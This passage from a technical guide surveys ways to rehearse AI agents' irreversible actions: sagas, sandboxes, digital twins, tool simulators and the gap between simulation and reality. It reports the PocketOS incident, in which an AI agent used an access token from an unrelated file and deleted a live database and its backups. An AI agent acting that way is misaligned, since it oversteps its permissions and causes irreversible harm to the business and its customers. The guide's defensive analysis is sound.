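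The results of Yu and colleagues also suggest that rolling back too readily can hurt performance. An older method, GA-Rollback, rolled back about three times per science task, compared with about once for theirs, and for two of the three models its average score was lower than that of an agent without any recovery. In one of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, a method that only reflects on its failures beat theirs by 2 points. They attribute this to the limit of 24 steps per task, which left little room for a second attempt. All of these tests measure completed tasks, not prevented damage, and they used environments that researchers could fully restore.

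### Compensation when an effect can't wait for the commit

A payment provider pays out a refund as soon as it accepts the request, so a database rollback can't undo it. A clean-up that takes all day can't run as a single transaction, because it would keep thousands of rows locked. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga* for such long jobs. The designer splits the job into short transactions T1, T2, ..., Tn, each of which commits immediately. Every step except the last also gets a compensating transaction C. If the job fails after step Tj, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order by running Cj, ..., C2, C1.

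The account clean-up could become a saga of four steps:

| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| T1. Copy the accounts and credit balances to an archive | Delete the archive |
| T2. Delete the accounts | Put the rows back from the archive |
| T3. Refund the balances, using the archived amounts | Ask the customers to return the money |
| T4. Email the owners | None needed, as this is the last step |

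The steps that are hardest to reverse should come last, after everything else has succeeded. If the email server fails after the company has issued refunds, the company should retry the emails rather than reclaim the money.

Kang and colleagues describe recent agent systems that revive the idea. In SagaLLM, a 2025 system by Chang and Geng, a language model writes the compensating actions while it plans the job, and the system runs them in reverse order if a step fails. Kang and colleagues tested a simplified version of SagaLLM alongside their own gate in the customer-service simulations. It beat the unprotected agent in 7 of 18 combinations of model and domain, and in the retail domain it cut the score of one of the stronger models by more than half. Because they tested an adaptation, the result is only weak evidence about SagaLLM itself.

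STRATUS repairs faults in cloud services, and keeps or undoes each group of actions depending on its effect. Kang and colleagues report that it records a checkpoint, lets its agents attempt a limited repair, and compares a single score for how badly the service is doing before and after. If the score has got worse, an undo agent reverses the actions, most recent first, using a stack of everything the other agents did. Otherwise the repair stands. For example, if an agent restarts a server while five programs are failing, STRATUS keeps the change if the number falls to three and undoes it if the number rises to eight.

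This works when damage shows up in the score quickly. The wrongful deletion of 8,100 accounts might not crash any programs, and a system that watches only for failing programs would then accept it. Such a system would also accept the deletion of the storage volume, because nothing would fail until the billing job looked for the volume on the first of the month. The actions also take effect in the live system before the comparison, so it must be possible to undo them afterward.

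Compensation is weaker than rollback. While a transaction is open, nobody outside it can act on its changes, but a saga exposes each step as soon as it commits. A customer can find their account missing before the compensation restores it, and another program can produce a report from the incomplete data. Restoring the accounts afterwards doesn't correct the report. Compensation can also leave some losses unrecovered, such as a cancellation fee. Kang and colleagues' gate therefore reduces a compensating action's score by a fraction that reflects the loss, while an exact reversal keeps its full score. With a starting score of 0.95 and a loss of 25%, a compensating action scores 0.71, which is below their threshold of 0.8.

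A compensating action is a new action in the live system and can itself fail. The archive from T1 may lack a column, or the database may reject the restored rows because someone has reused an account number. It is too late to discover this after the deletion, so before the agent runs T2, the company should restore the archive into a separate copy of the database and check that the accounts come back with their balances.

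## Copies of the system: sandboxes, staging environments and digital twins

Restoring the archive into a separate database is a *run in a copy*, a rehearsal in which the agent carries out the action on a copy and then on the original. Unlike a preview or an open transaction, a copy lets the action finish, so the agent can also see how other programs react. For example, the company can copy the old storage volume and the programs around it, delete the copied volume, and start the monthly billing job by hand. The job fails, so the company learns before the first of the month that billing needs the volume.

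The drawback is that the company has to rely on the original behaving as the copy did. A useful copy must therefore match the original in everything that affects the action (*resemblance*). It must also prevent anything done in it from reaching the original or the outside world (*isolation*).

Engineers often create a sandbox for one task and then throw it away, whereas a whole team may share a staging environment. A *digital twin* represents a particular real system, such as a factory or a network, and uses data from that system to stay up to date.

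### What the copy has to contain

| Part of the system | How a gap in the copy could mislead the agent during the account clean-up |
|---|---|
| Code | The copy runs an older database design without the cascade rule. The credit balances survive the deletion there, but not in the live system. |
| Configuration | The copy's database tool waits for a commit, while the live one saves at once. The agent can undo its deletion only in the copy. |
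| Data | Every invented test customer has a login date, so the query seems to work. |
| Permissions | The agent is an administrator in the copy. In the live system it may delete accounts but not issue refunds, so it stops halfway. |
| Connected services | A stand-in for the payment provider accepts every refund. The real provider rejects refunds to closed accounts. |
| Load | Nobody else uses the copy, so the deletion holds nobody up. In the live system, customers have to wait to log in. |

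The dangerous difference here is between the staging data and the live data. Suppose the staging database holds 500 invented customers, 60 of whom last logged in more than two years ago. The query deletes those 60. The agent concludes that it works, runs it on the live database, and deletes 9,300 accounts.

A copy of the real data would contain the blank dates, but it would also put customers' names and addresses where more people can usually read them. Companies often deal with this by *masking* the data, which means replacing personal details with invented ones. The masking program must leave empty fields empty, because if it fills in the blank dates, the rehearsal will pass again.

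A small copy can also hide problems that appear only at full size. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a system that helps security staff contain intruders in a computer network. It needs a database of which computers log in to which others. Loading 100,000 of these connections took 38 seconds, but the same method had not finished loading 24 million, roughly a day's traffic in the researchers' data, after six hours. Most connections involved a few busy machines, such as file servers, and the parallel loading programs kept waiting for each other to release the locks on those machines' database records. A method that avoided those locks took 14 minutes.

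In the same project, the researchers first let a university computing cluster spread the system's programs across several machines. The cluster doesn't automatically pass ordinary traffic between its machines, so the programs could not reach each other. The user interface still loaded but displayed empty answers. Testing all the programs on one machine would not have exposed this configuration problem.

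No copy matches its original in every respect, but it only needs to match in those that affect the action being tested. For example, a copy used to test an agent that deletes thousands of rows from a busy database should reproduce the load on that database, which hardly matters for an agent that corrects a spelling mistake on a web page. Before trusting a copy, the company should list what the action reads, changes and triggers, and first check that the copy matches the original in those parts.

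### Five kinds of sandbox and how they fail

The word "sandbox" covers very different things. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, define it broadly as a controlled environment for testing an AI system at limited risk, with ways to isolate the system, watch it, intervene and record what happened. They distinguish five overlapping kinds:

| Kind | What it offers | Typical failure |
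|---|---|---|
| Simulation-based | Safe, repeatable trials in a modelled world, such as a driving simulator | People overestimate how well the results carry over to reality |
| Digital twin | A model tied to a real asset by a flow of data | The connection gives attackers another way in, or the twin creates false confidence |
| Adversarial or security | Controlled attacks and faults | The imagined attacker is too limited, or the test omits physical consequences |
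| Regulatory | A supervised trial in a legal framework | People mistake participation for technical approval |
| Agent-based | Tasks in which an agent uses tools, websites and accounts over many steps | The environment omits physical, legal, privacy, identity or security consequences |

Singh and colleagues focus mainly on evaluating a whole system before its release, whereas a rehearsal checks one action. The failure of agent-based sandboxes applies to both. In a sandbox, the account clean-up can finish without an error even though it deletes some invoices that the company must keep by law. The sandbox contains the database but not the company's legal duties, so someone who knows those duties has to check the result.

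A staging environment is closest to what Singh and colleagues call a testbed, a setup for trying out a class of systems. They argue that a testbed's results apply only to the hardware, software, workload and timing it reproduces.

Combining several kinds of copy can fill gaps in the evidence, but Singh and colleagues warn that it can also open a new route for commands or data to leave the sandbox. For example, when engineers test a robot's control software against a simulated arm, a delayed command can only corrupt the simulation, but once they connect a real arm to make the test more realistic, the same command can move a motor. They then need an emergency stop that works independently of the software, because a stop command waiting in the same blocked queue as the other commands won't stop the arm.

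### Realism against isolation

It is hard to make a copy both realistic and isolated, because much of a live system's behaviour comes from its connections to other systems. Suppose the company wants to rehearse the refunds. If it connects the copy to the real payment provider, it learns exactly which refunds the provider accepts, but it also pays out real money. If it writes its own stand-in for the provider, no money moves, but the stand-in rejects only the refunds its programmer expected the provider to reject. Many payment providers offer a test account, which is a reasonable compromise because the provider's own software checks the request, although the customers' real cards and balances are missing.

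Copying a live system exactly can break the copy's isolation. The live system's configuration files contain the addresses and passwords of its database, email server and payment provider. If the company copies them unchanged, the programs in the copy connect to the live services. Copied data can cause the same problem. Suppose the company copies its database while the outbox holds 40 unsent refunds, and the live system sends them a minute later. When someone starts the copy, its sending program finds the same 40 requests and sends them again, so the customers receive their money twice.

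The company can prevent this by preparing the copy in a fixed order:

1. Block all outgoing connections before starting any program in the copy.
2. Replace every password and access token with one that works only inside the copy.
3. Empty the outbox and switch off scheduled jobs.
4. Start the programs, then open only the connections that the rehearsal needs, each to a test account or a stand-in.

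Blocking connections first matters because the company may overlook a password in an old script. If the copy has no route to the live database, the password does no harm. Leaving a test environment connected to the internet removes this protection. Singh and colleagues make a related point about simulated machinery, where a login from the host computer can give a test access to real systems.

An isolated copy can still receive data from the real system. A digital twin needs a steady supply of readings, and engineers can set up the link so that readings come in but commands can't go out. That link still carries some risk, because an attacker who falsifies the readings can make a harmful command look safe in the twin.

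### Checking a command in a digital twin

The security system SENTINEL-RL includes a digital twin for checking commands before they run. When one computer makes 25 logins within ten seconds, the system raises an alert. A small trained program, which is not a language model, then decides what to investigate. It may recommend cutting a computer off from the network or disabling a user's account. Language models explain the recommendation to the security staff and check that the evidence supports it.

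Containing an intruder can do more damage than the intruder does. If the suspicious computer is the network's only DNS server, which translates names into network addresses, quarantining it would cut off most services for everyone. The system therefore first runs the command in a twin that mirrors how the network's computers are currently connected, which Vallabhaneni and colleagues call the Response Sandbox. The twin predicts which other services would fail, and the system adds a report to the incident record. Commands that the designers classify as irreversible also need a person's approval, and the agent must supply a script to undo each action it proposes.

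The design is sensible, but there is no evidence yet of how well the twin works. Vallabhaneni and colleagues measured how fast the system loads data, how quickly it raises alerts, and how accurately it detects intruders, but not whether the twin predicts outages correctly. Their breakdown of the system's median response time of 6.3 seconds also omits the twin, so the delay it adds is unknown. A map of connections should show that a quarantine would isolate the only DNS server. It is less likely to show that 200 programs would react by retrying their requests every second and overload another server, because this depends on how the programs behave.

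In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had an AI model plan two drives for the Mars rover Perseverance. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* identifies the model as Claude. The engineers couldn't correct a mistake as it happened, because a signal takes about 4 to 24 minutes to arrive. A bad drive can also be irreversible. The rover Spirit became stuck in soft soil in 2009, and NASA eventually gave up trying to free it (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*).

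The engineers went through these steps:

1. Claude studied images taken from orbit and data on the steepness of the ground. It identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples.
2. It wrote a route as a series of waypoints, which are points for the rover to reach in order, in the command language that human planners also use.
3. The engineers ran the commands through JPL's digital twin of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the measurements that describe the rover's condition.
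4. They sent the commands to Mars, and Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later.

NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes the digital twin as a way to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Space.com's report, *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI*, describes a broader purpose, confirming that the rover could safely carry out the plan. A replica of the rover can show that the flight software accepts a command and that the simulated wheels turn as intended, but predicting whether real sand will bear the rover's weight requires accurate data about the ground. Perseverance also compared possible paths with its own cameras and software as it drove, which gave it some protection against errors in the plan. Two successful drives can't show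 how often the twin would catch a dangerous route.

Isolating the copy from the original was much easier for the rover than for a cloud service. The rover's twin is on Earth, and commands reach the rover only when engineers transmit them through NASA's Deep Space Network. A cloud service and its copy may be in the same account.

### PocketOS: a staging environment without a boundary

PocketOS had a staging environment at its hosting provider, Railway. Its AI agent was working there when it used an access token from an unrelated file to delete the volume holding the company's live database. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday 24 April 2026. The founder, Crane, said it took nine seconds.

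According to its own explanation, the agent only guessed that the deletion would stay within staging. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", the volume as it exists in one environment. A request to change where a program finds the volume applies to an instance, but a request to delete applies to the volume itself and permanently removes all its data. An agent could therefore find a volume while working in staging, delete it, and remove the production data too. Neither Crane nor Railway describes PocketOS's setup in enough detail to confirm that this happened.

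Railway's account contains the same ambiguity. Abdelwahab writes that separate environments prevent an action in one from reaching another, but also that people know the difference between production and staging "even when the API treats them the same". The API, the interface that received the agent's request, accepted the token for both environments. The agent treated the name "staging" as a limit on what its request could affect, although the name only described the environment's purpose.

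Abdelwahab and Crane disagree about whether a Railway token could have enforced that limit. Abdelwahab writes that Railway offered narrower tokens, including a project token that the user can restrict to a single environment. Crane writes that no Railway token could be restricted this way and that all of them had full powers. Both agree that the token in the file had far more access than it needed for its purpose, adding and removing web addresses. If Abdelwahab is right, a token restricted to staging could have prevented the deletion, provided that Railway also checked the environment when it received a deletion request.

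The backups were not isolated either. Railway's *Backups* states that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Crane says that PocketOS lost its volume backups along with the data and that the most recent backup it could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental offices that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the rental companies reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system kept billing some newer clients that were missing from the restored database.

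Accounts of the recovery differ, partly because people wrote them at different times. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that he announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered it. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another location, whether or not a customer has set up backups. In his version, the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Crane's version fits the published documentation and what he could see at the time. Both accounts can be true if only Railway could reach the surviving copies.

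Customers could not have relied on those copies. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer deleted the wrong one of two volumes through the same interface and lost a production database. The customer asked in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) whether any backup or snapshot survived. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and didn't mention disaster backups. The customer doesn't appear to have been using an AI agent, so the missing safeguard was dangerous for people too.

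A company can test the boundary around a staging environment before it lets an agent work there. From inside staging, it sends a harmless request to the live system, such as one to list the production volumes, and confirms that the live system refuses it. It should repeat the test with every token and password it can find in the files available to the agent. At PocketOS, the live system might have refused the agent's own login, but it would probably have accepted the token in the unrelated file. Keeping staging in a separate cloud account with no live credentials makes such access less likely.

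The company should also rehearse a recovery, but Railway's volume backups make that awkward. Customers can restore them only into the same project and environment, so a team can't test a production backup in staging. The team can restore the backup next to the live volume and review the change before applying it, but this means working in production. An additional backup with a different provider avoids the restriction and would also survive the volume's deletion.

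## Simulators that predict the outcome: emulated tools and world models

Companies can rarely copy systems they depend on but don't own, such as a payment provider's platform, a supplier's ordering site or an airline's booking system. Some of these systems offer a preview or a test account, but many offer neither. When neither is available, an agent can still use a model to predict what an action would do, although the result is only an estimate.

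The predictor is a function W that takes the current state s and a proposed action a, and returns a predicted next state ŝ:

ŝ = W(s, a)

"State" here means whatever describes the situation to the agent. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based simulators, includes web pages, terminal output, tool responses and users' replies. If the agent in the account clean-up is about to refund a €40 balance, the state is the customer's payment record and the action is the refund request. The simulator might return "refund accepted, remaining balance €0" or "rejected, card expired". The agent or a separate program scores that prediction against the task before anyone sends the real request.

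### Why a language model can act as a simulator

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) applies this to records of agents at work, in which actions and their results alternate. A model trained to continue these records learns to predict the agent's next action and also, like a simulator, the result of that action. General text already gives a model some of this knowledge, and training on interaction records improves its predictions.

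A simulator can write out the complete next state, which works well for short outputs such as the result of a command. But a web page may contain thousands of words, and a click may change only a few of them, so many web simulators describe just the change.

The builder also has to choose whether a language model makes each prediction itself or writes a program that makes them. A program that subtracts each refund from the balance will still do so correctly on the thousandth refund, whereas a language model may lose track of the balance. But a program covers only the rules its author thought of, while a language model will produce some answer for almost any action.

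### Looking several steps ahead

Some mistakes become visible only after a few steps. Suppose an agent has to move a hotel booking by one day, and the website offers the buttons "Modify" and "Cancel and rebook". Both open a harmless-looking form, but the one behind "Cancel and rebook" leads to a cancellation fee. An agent that predicts two steps ahead may see the fee, while one that predicts a single step sees only two similar forms.

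This technique is called *lookahead*. Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R-WoM*, describe it as a loop:

1. The agent proposes m candidate actions.
2. For each candidate, the simulator predicts the next state. A model chooses a plausible follow-up action, the simulator predicts its result, and so on for k steps. This chain of imagined steps is a *rollout*.
3. A model or a program gives each rollout a score r for how well it serves the task.
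4. The agent carries out the candidate with the highest score, a* = arg max r(aⱼ). It then observes the real result and starts again.

Lookahead multiplies the number of model calls. If each prediction, follow-up action and score takes one call, looking k steps ahead from one candidate action takes k predictions, k − 1 follow-up actions and one score, or 2k calls. With three candidates and three steps, the agent makes 18 calls, plus one to propose the candidates, compared with a single call without lookahead.

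Mei and colleagues reduce the computation in three ways. Their simulator writes a whole rollout in one pass, the agent proposes several candidates only when it is unsure, and it drops candidates that amount to the same action. They also have the model rank the rollouts against each other, because scoring each one separately often fails to distinguish plausible options.

### Web agents that predict the next page

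Mei and colleagues credit WebDreamer, a 2024 system by Gu and colleagues, with pioneering this approach for agents that use websites. WebDreamer uses a language model to predict the result of each candidate action and a language model to score the predictions. The predictions rely on what the model learned in training, so they can be wrong about a website that the model knows poorly or that has since changed.

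R-WoM gives the simulator tutorials for the website or program in question. Mei and colleagues first asked three language models to write complete plans for 40 tasks and compared these with the procedures in the tutorials. Without the tutorials, 50–65% of the plans matched. With them, 85–95% did. They then measured how many tasks the agents completed. These are the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

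| Agent | Desktop tasks (OSWorld) | Web tasks (WebArena) |
|---|---|---|
| No lookahead, no tutorials | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| Tutorials only | 27.8% | 32.8% |
| Lookahead only (WebDreamer) | 31.2% | 31.9% |
| Lookahead with tutorials (R-WoM) | 38.5% | 34.6% |

On desktop tasks, the tutorials helped only when the agent used them to look ahead, while on web tasks just reading them gave most of the gain. Mei and colleagues chose tasks for which tutorials existed, which favours their method, although they also found smaller gains with tutorials generated from recordings of other agents. WebDreamer's success rate fell when it looked more than two steps ahead, and R-WoM's fell beyond three, because mistakes in early predictions carry over into later ones.

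The best of several candidate actions may still be bad. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called WAC, whose simulator predicts one step ahead. A judge model rates each predicted result 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains the rating. If no candidate reaches a set threshold, the system returns the explanations to the agent, which proposes new actions.

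WAC completed 24.5% of 233 tasks on the test set VisualWebArena, while WebDreamer and an agent without lookahead each completed 22.7%. On 300 tasks on live websites, WAC completed 16.0%, WebDreamer 14.7% and the agent without lookahead 12.7%. WAC completed about four more tasks than WebDreamer on each set, so chance could explain much of the difference. WAC also did better on smaller subsets with two other models, but those subsets contain only a few dozen tasks each.

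WAC also limits the number of correction attempts. When it reaches the limit, the agent carries out the highest-rated action even though the judge has rejected every candidate. That is reasonable for a click that opens a menu, but before a purchase or a deletion, the agent should ask a person or stop.

### Emulated tools, from ToolEmu to Gecko

Agents that call tools instead of clicking on pages need a simulator that produces tool responses. ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2023) introduced the use of a language model to simulate the tools, so that researchers could look for risky behaviour in agents without building each tool. Later emulators added real data, explicit checks or special training.

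One of these successors is StableToolBench. According to Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gecko*, it needs recorded responses from the real tool, answers invalid requests that a real server would reject, and treats each call separately. Their own emulator, Gecko, needs only a tool's description. It handles a call in four stages:

1. **Check the arguments.** Fixed rules reject a call if the tool doesn't exist, a required value is missing or a value has the wrong type. A language model then looks for values of the right type but the wrong meaning, such as "Apple Inc." where a share-price tool expects the ticker symbol AAPL.
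2. **Simulate the response.** A language model writes a reply in the tool's format that is consistent with earlier calls.
3. **Estimate the state.** A language model keeps a short description of what the calls have changed so far. If the shopping cart held three apples and a call removed one, it now holds two.
4. **Judge completion.** A language model turns the user's request into a checklist, compares the calls, responses and estimated state with it, and lists anything missing.

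Another component converts tool descriptions into a common format. In one example from the paper, the user wants a folder called "temp" inside one called "document". The agent's first plan creates the two side by side. The estimated state shows the misplaced folder, the judge marks the attempt as failed, and the agent revises its plan. Every retry starts from the same snapshot of the state, so the misplaced folder doesn't carry over.

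Zhang and colleagues tested the argument check with three helper models. It accepted every correct argument and caught every formal error, but only 63–71% of the errors in meaning. This matters for irreversible actions because a refund of €400 instead of €40 is an error in meaning that is formally correct.

They also tested the judge on plans that GPT-4o had written for tasks with several rounds. They ran the plans once with real tools and once with simulated ones, and compared the judge's verdicts with the official scoring:

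| | Real tools | Simulated tools |
|---|---|---|
| Successful plans that the judge approved | 96.7% | 91.3% |
| Failed plans that the judge rejected | 87.5% | 87.5% |

With simulated tools in place of real ones, the judge rejected more correct plans but did not approve more failed ones. It already approved one failed plan in eight when it had real results. GPT-4o usually gets 61 plans in 100 right on this test. Of those 100 plans, the judge with simulated tools would approve about 56 correct ones and 5 wrong ones, so roughly one approval in twelve would be a mistake.

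### What Gecko adds, and what it doesn't stop

When the judge approves a plan, Gecko's harness adds it to the user's request as guidance, and the agent then does the task with real tools. This raised GPT-4o's score from 76.93% to 84.62% on BFCLv3, a standard test of whether models choose the right tools and arguments. The much newer GPT-5.5 rose from 75.63% to 81.11%. It gained less on simulated customer-service tasks, rising from 85.5% to 87.9%.

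Zhang and colleagues compared Gecko with other ways of using extra computation on BFCLv3's multi-round tasks. GPT-4o scored 61.0% alone, 64.5% when it revised its own answer, 66.0% with a majority vote among five answers, and 72.0% with Gecko. Replacing the judge with a rule that approved any plan containing a tool call cut Gecko's score to 61.5%, so almost the whole gain depended on the judge's feedback. Putting all the stages into one long prompt gave 58.0%, which was worse than no simulation.

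On these tasks, Gecko used 108,700 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) per task, compared with 30,200 for GPT-4o alone. On simpler tasks that need one call, allowing three retries increased the average time from 7.5 to 18.1 seconds and the price from about 1 cent to 2.6 cents. Most of the improvement came from the first retry. The extra time and money are worth spending before an irreversible action, but there is little reason to spend them on reading a file.

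Gecko improves plans, but it doesn't block actions. If all the simulated attempts fail, the agent goes ahead with the real tools and no guidance. This does little harm on a benchmark, where a wrong action only loses a point. A company that wanted protection would have to add a check that stops the agent or calls a person after repeated failures.

The tests also used the same model to plan the calls, simulate the responses and judge the result. Zhang and colleagues did this so that a stronger helper model couldn't account for the gains, but it means a misunderstanding in the plan can reappear in the simulation. If the model wrongly believes that a tool expects amounts in euros instead of cents, it may enter 40 to refund €40 and then simulate a €40 refund, when the real tool would refund 40 cents.

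### Simulating a whole plan at once

Gecko's agent can still adapt when a real tool responds differently from the simulated one. *MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026) tested agents that simulate a complete plan and then carry it out without revising it. The 24 test tasks required tools from two or three servers, and a language model scored the results.

With simulation, the score for choosing correct call parameters rose from 31.3% for an ordinary agent to between 40.4% and 65.9%, depending on the set-up, but the score for fulfilling the user's request fell from 46.8% to between 31.4% and 38.5%. The ordinary agent made more failed calls, but it saw the real errors and tried again. The agents with simulators couldn't do this, because Ganapavarapu and Patel left out plan revision to save money. The experiment therefore shows that simulated results are a poor substitute for real ones during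 a task, but not that simulating first is harmful if the agent can adapt afterwards.

The ordinary agent used 49,000 tokens per task on average, while the simulator set-up with the highest token use averaged 302,000. That set-up used a small model trained specifically to simulate tools, and it had the lowest overall score. Large general-purpose models were better simulators in most comparisons.

### A trained simulator that checks purchases

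Models trained specifically for this task did much better in another study. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, trained two small open models on tens of thousands of recorded interactions in each of five text environments. Given the history and the next action, the models had to predict the environment's response word for word. In a simulated household, they did so more than 99% of the time, compared with 77% for the best model without this training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples in its prompt.

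The most relevant experiment used WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has to find and buy a product that matches a request. The purchase is irreversible there, because it ends the task. Before checking out, the agent asked the trained simulator what would happen. If the simulator predicted success, the agent made the purchase. Otherwise it kept shopping. Li and colleagues varied the maximum number of checks per task:

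| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0% | 31.0% | 29.5% | 28.0% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 33.9% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

All seven agents in the study did better with checks than without, but only GPT-4o improved steadily as the limit on checks rose, and the strongest agents gained just a few points. Li and colleagues explain that repeated checks add to the agent's context and change its behaviour, which moves it away from the situations in the simulator's training data. They recommend two to ten checks. Because the differences are so small, they may also be partly due to chance.

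Checking only the purchase is a sensible way to use a simulator, because it avoids simulating every click. Building one for a real shop would be harder, though. The training data recorded whether each task had succeeded, so the simulator learned to predict whether the benchmark would score the task as a success, along with the next page. A real checkout page only confirms the order, and doesn't show whether the customer wanted the blue jacket or the black one. A company would need records of past purchases labeled as correct or mistaken.

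WebShop was also the hardest of the four environments in which Li and colleagues tested longer interactions. They had agents complete tasks inside the simulator, then repeated the same actions in the real environment. With one of the two trained simulators, the repeated actions succeeded 91–96% as often as agents working directly in the real environment for the three more predictable environments, but only 67% as often for WebShop, mainly because the simulator generated search results that didn't match the shop's products.

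### Information that a simulator lacks

A language model fills gaps in its information with whatever is most likely, but the accidents that a rehearsal should prevent often come from something unusual in the live system, such as the blank login dates in the account clean-up. A simulator given only the query and the design of the table could easily predict that about 1,200 accounts will disappear, because the task leads it to expect that number.

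**Hidden configuration.** Other mistakes come from settings that the simulator wrongly assumes. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer et al., 2026) describes a script that clears out old build files and finds the project folder through a setting that exists on GitHub's automated build machines. The simulator assumed the agent's machine had this setting too, and predicted a harmless clean-up. The machine didn't have it, so the real script would have deleted the system programs in /bin. More training can't completely solve this, because the setting depends on the particular machine. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a simulator that covers seven kinds of agent environment, from terminals to graphical interfaces, has the same limitation.

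**Other parties' behaviour.** A simulator can write a believable complaint in response to the clean-up email, but it can't predict which customers will complain. The survey by Li and colleagues treats users as something to model separately, with their own preferences and intentions. Companies also behave in ways that their documentation and tool descriptions don't cover. For example, a payment provider may hold a refund because its fraud system has flagged the account.

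**Exact outputs.** In *From Word to World*, none of the seven untrained models exactly reproduced any response from a collection of varied online tools, while the trained models did so in about 49% of cases. An approximate answer is often enough to judge a plan, but not when a later step needs the exact value. If a simulator invents a refund reference number and the agent keeps it in its notes, the agent may later send that number to a customer. The harness should therefore delete simulated values before the real run starts.

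Imgrund and colleagues show that people can also write content that misleads these simulators, so a simulator's approval is weak evidence when an action involves material from strangers. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) warns that a confidently wrong simulator can be worse than none.

Giving the simulator real information closes some of these gaps. The agent can usually run read-only actions for real, since they change nothing, and simulate only the actions that write. Zhang and colleagues did this in their customer-service tests, where about half of the tools only looked things up. When Li and colleagues gave their WebShop simulator real search results to start from, GPT-4o's figure on the repeat test rose from 56% to nearly 100%. For the refunds, the agent would read each customer's real balance and account status, then simulate only the payment. The simulator would still miss a rule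 against refunds to closed accounts if the provider had never written that rule down.

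## How faithful rehearsals are and what a pass proves

Robots that learn a task in simulation often do worse on real hardware. Engineers call this loss the *sim-to-real gap*. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that run on language models. It defines the gap as G = ψₛ − ψᵣ, where ψₛ is the agent's score in simulation and ψᵣ is its score on the same measure in the real environment. An agent that handles 90% of refunds correctly in a test account and 70% in the live one has a gap of 20 points.

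### Four differences between rehearsal and reality

Liu and colleagues sort the causes using the *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step. Four parts of it can differ between a rehearsal and the live system: what the agent observes, what its actions do, how the state changes, and what counts as success.

The inputs an agent sees in rehearsal can differ from those it sees in real use. For example, a company might rehearse its refund tool with tidy English requests, and then a real customer writes in Chinese. The agent may understand the request and choose the right tool, but fill in a value in Chinese where the tool accepts only English. Liu and colleagues cite figures in which switching the instructions from English to Chinese raised GPT-5's error rate from 13.5% to 28.5%, and that of the open model Qwen3-Next-80B from 5.5% to 46.5%.

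The same request can have a different effect in the live system than in the copy. For example, the copy might have one tool called "delete_account", which archives the data before deleting it, while the live system also has a second tool with that name, from another supplier, which doesn't. The agent could rehearse with the first tool and then run the second. Real services can also carry out an action later than the simulation assumes.

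A real run can change the state differently from its rehearsal because simulated tools tend to answer at once and never fail. Suppose the real payment provider pays out a €40 refund, but its reply gets lost. The agent sees a time-out that never occurred in the rehearsal, sends the request again, and the customer receives €80.

A rehearsal may also define success more narrowly than the company does, for example by checking only whether the refund went through when the company also cares about fees, delays and annoyed customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 language models playing customers with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks with the same agent. The simulated customers gave more information at the start than the people did and objected less when a conversation went badly. Language models that rated the conversations also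 often gave higher scores than people did. Rehearsing the clean-up emails on simulated customers would therefore probably give results that are too encouraging.

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, measured how much each kind of difference reduces an agent's accuracy. They altered 199 short tool-use tasks in 22 ways, each based on a bug report or a published study, and compared the accuracy of 21 models on the original and altered tasks.

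| Difference | What the researchers changed | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typos and rewordings in requests and tool descriptions | Under 5 points |
| Action | Added a second tool with the same name, or a similar but wrong tool | 10–20 points |
| State change | Made the first call fail, for example with a time-out or login error | About 30 points |
| Success | Gave tools misleading names or descriptions of their speed and cost | About 40 points |

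These figures describe agents, not rehearsals, but they suggest what a rehearsal in clean conditions would hide. The loss from failed calls matters most for irreversible actions. One of the small models gave up in 47% of its failures on these tests and made a wrong call in the other 53%. The 40-point loss reflects a narrower problem than it appears to, in which tool names ending in words such as "Fast" or "Budget" led models to choose the wrong tool even when its description listed a higher cost.

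The 21 models were fairly small, apart from OpenAI's o4-mini, so today's best models may lose less. But larger models in the test did not reliably lose less than smaller ones. The low figure for observations covers only typos and rewordings. A change of language caused a far larger loss in the figures from Liu and colleagues, so differences in what the agent reads aren't necessarily harmless.

### Replaying recorded calls

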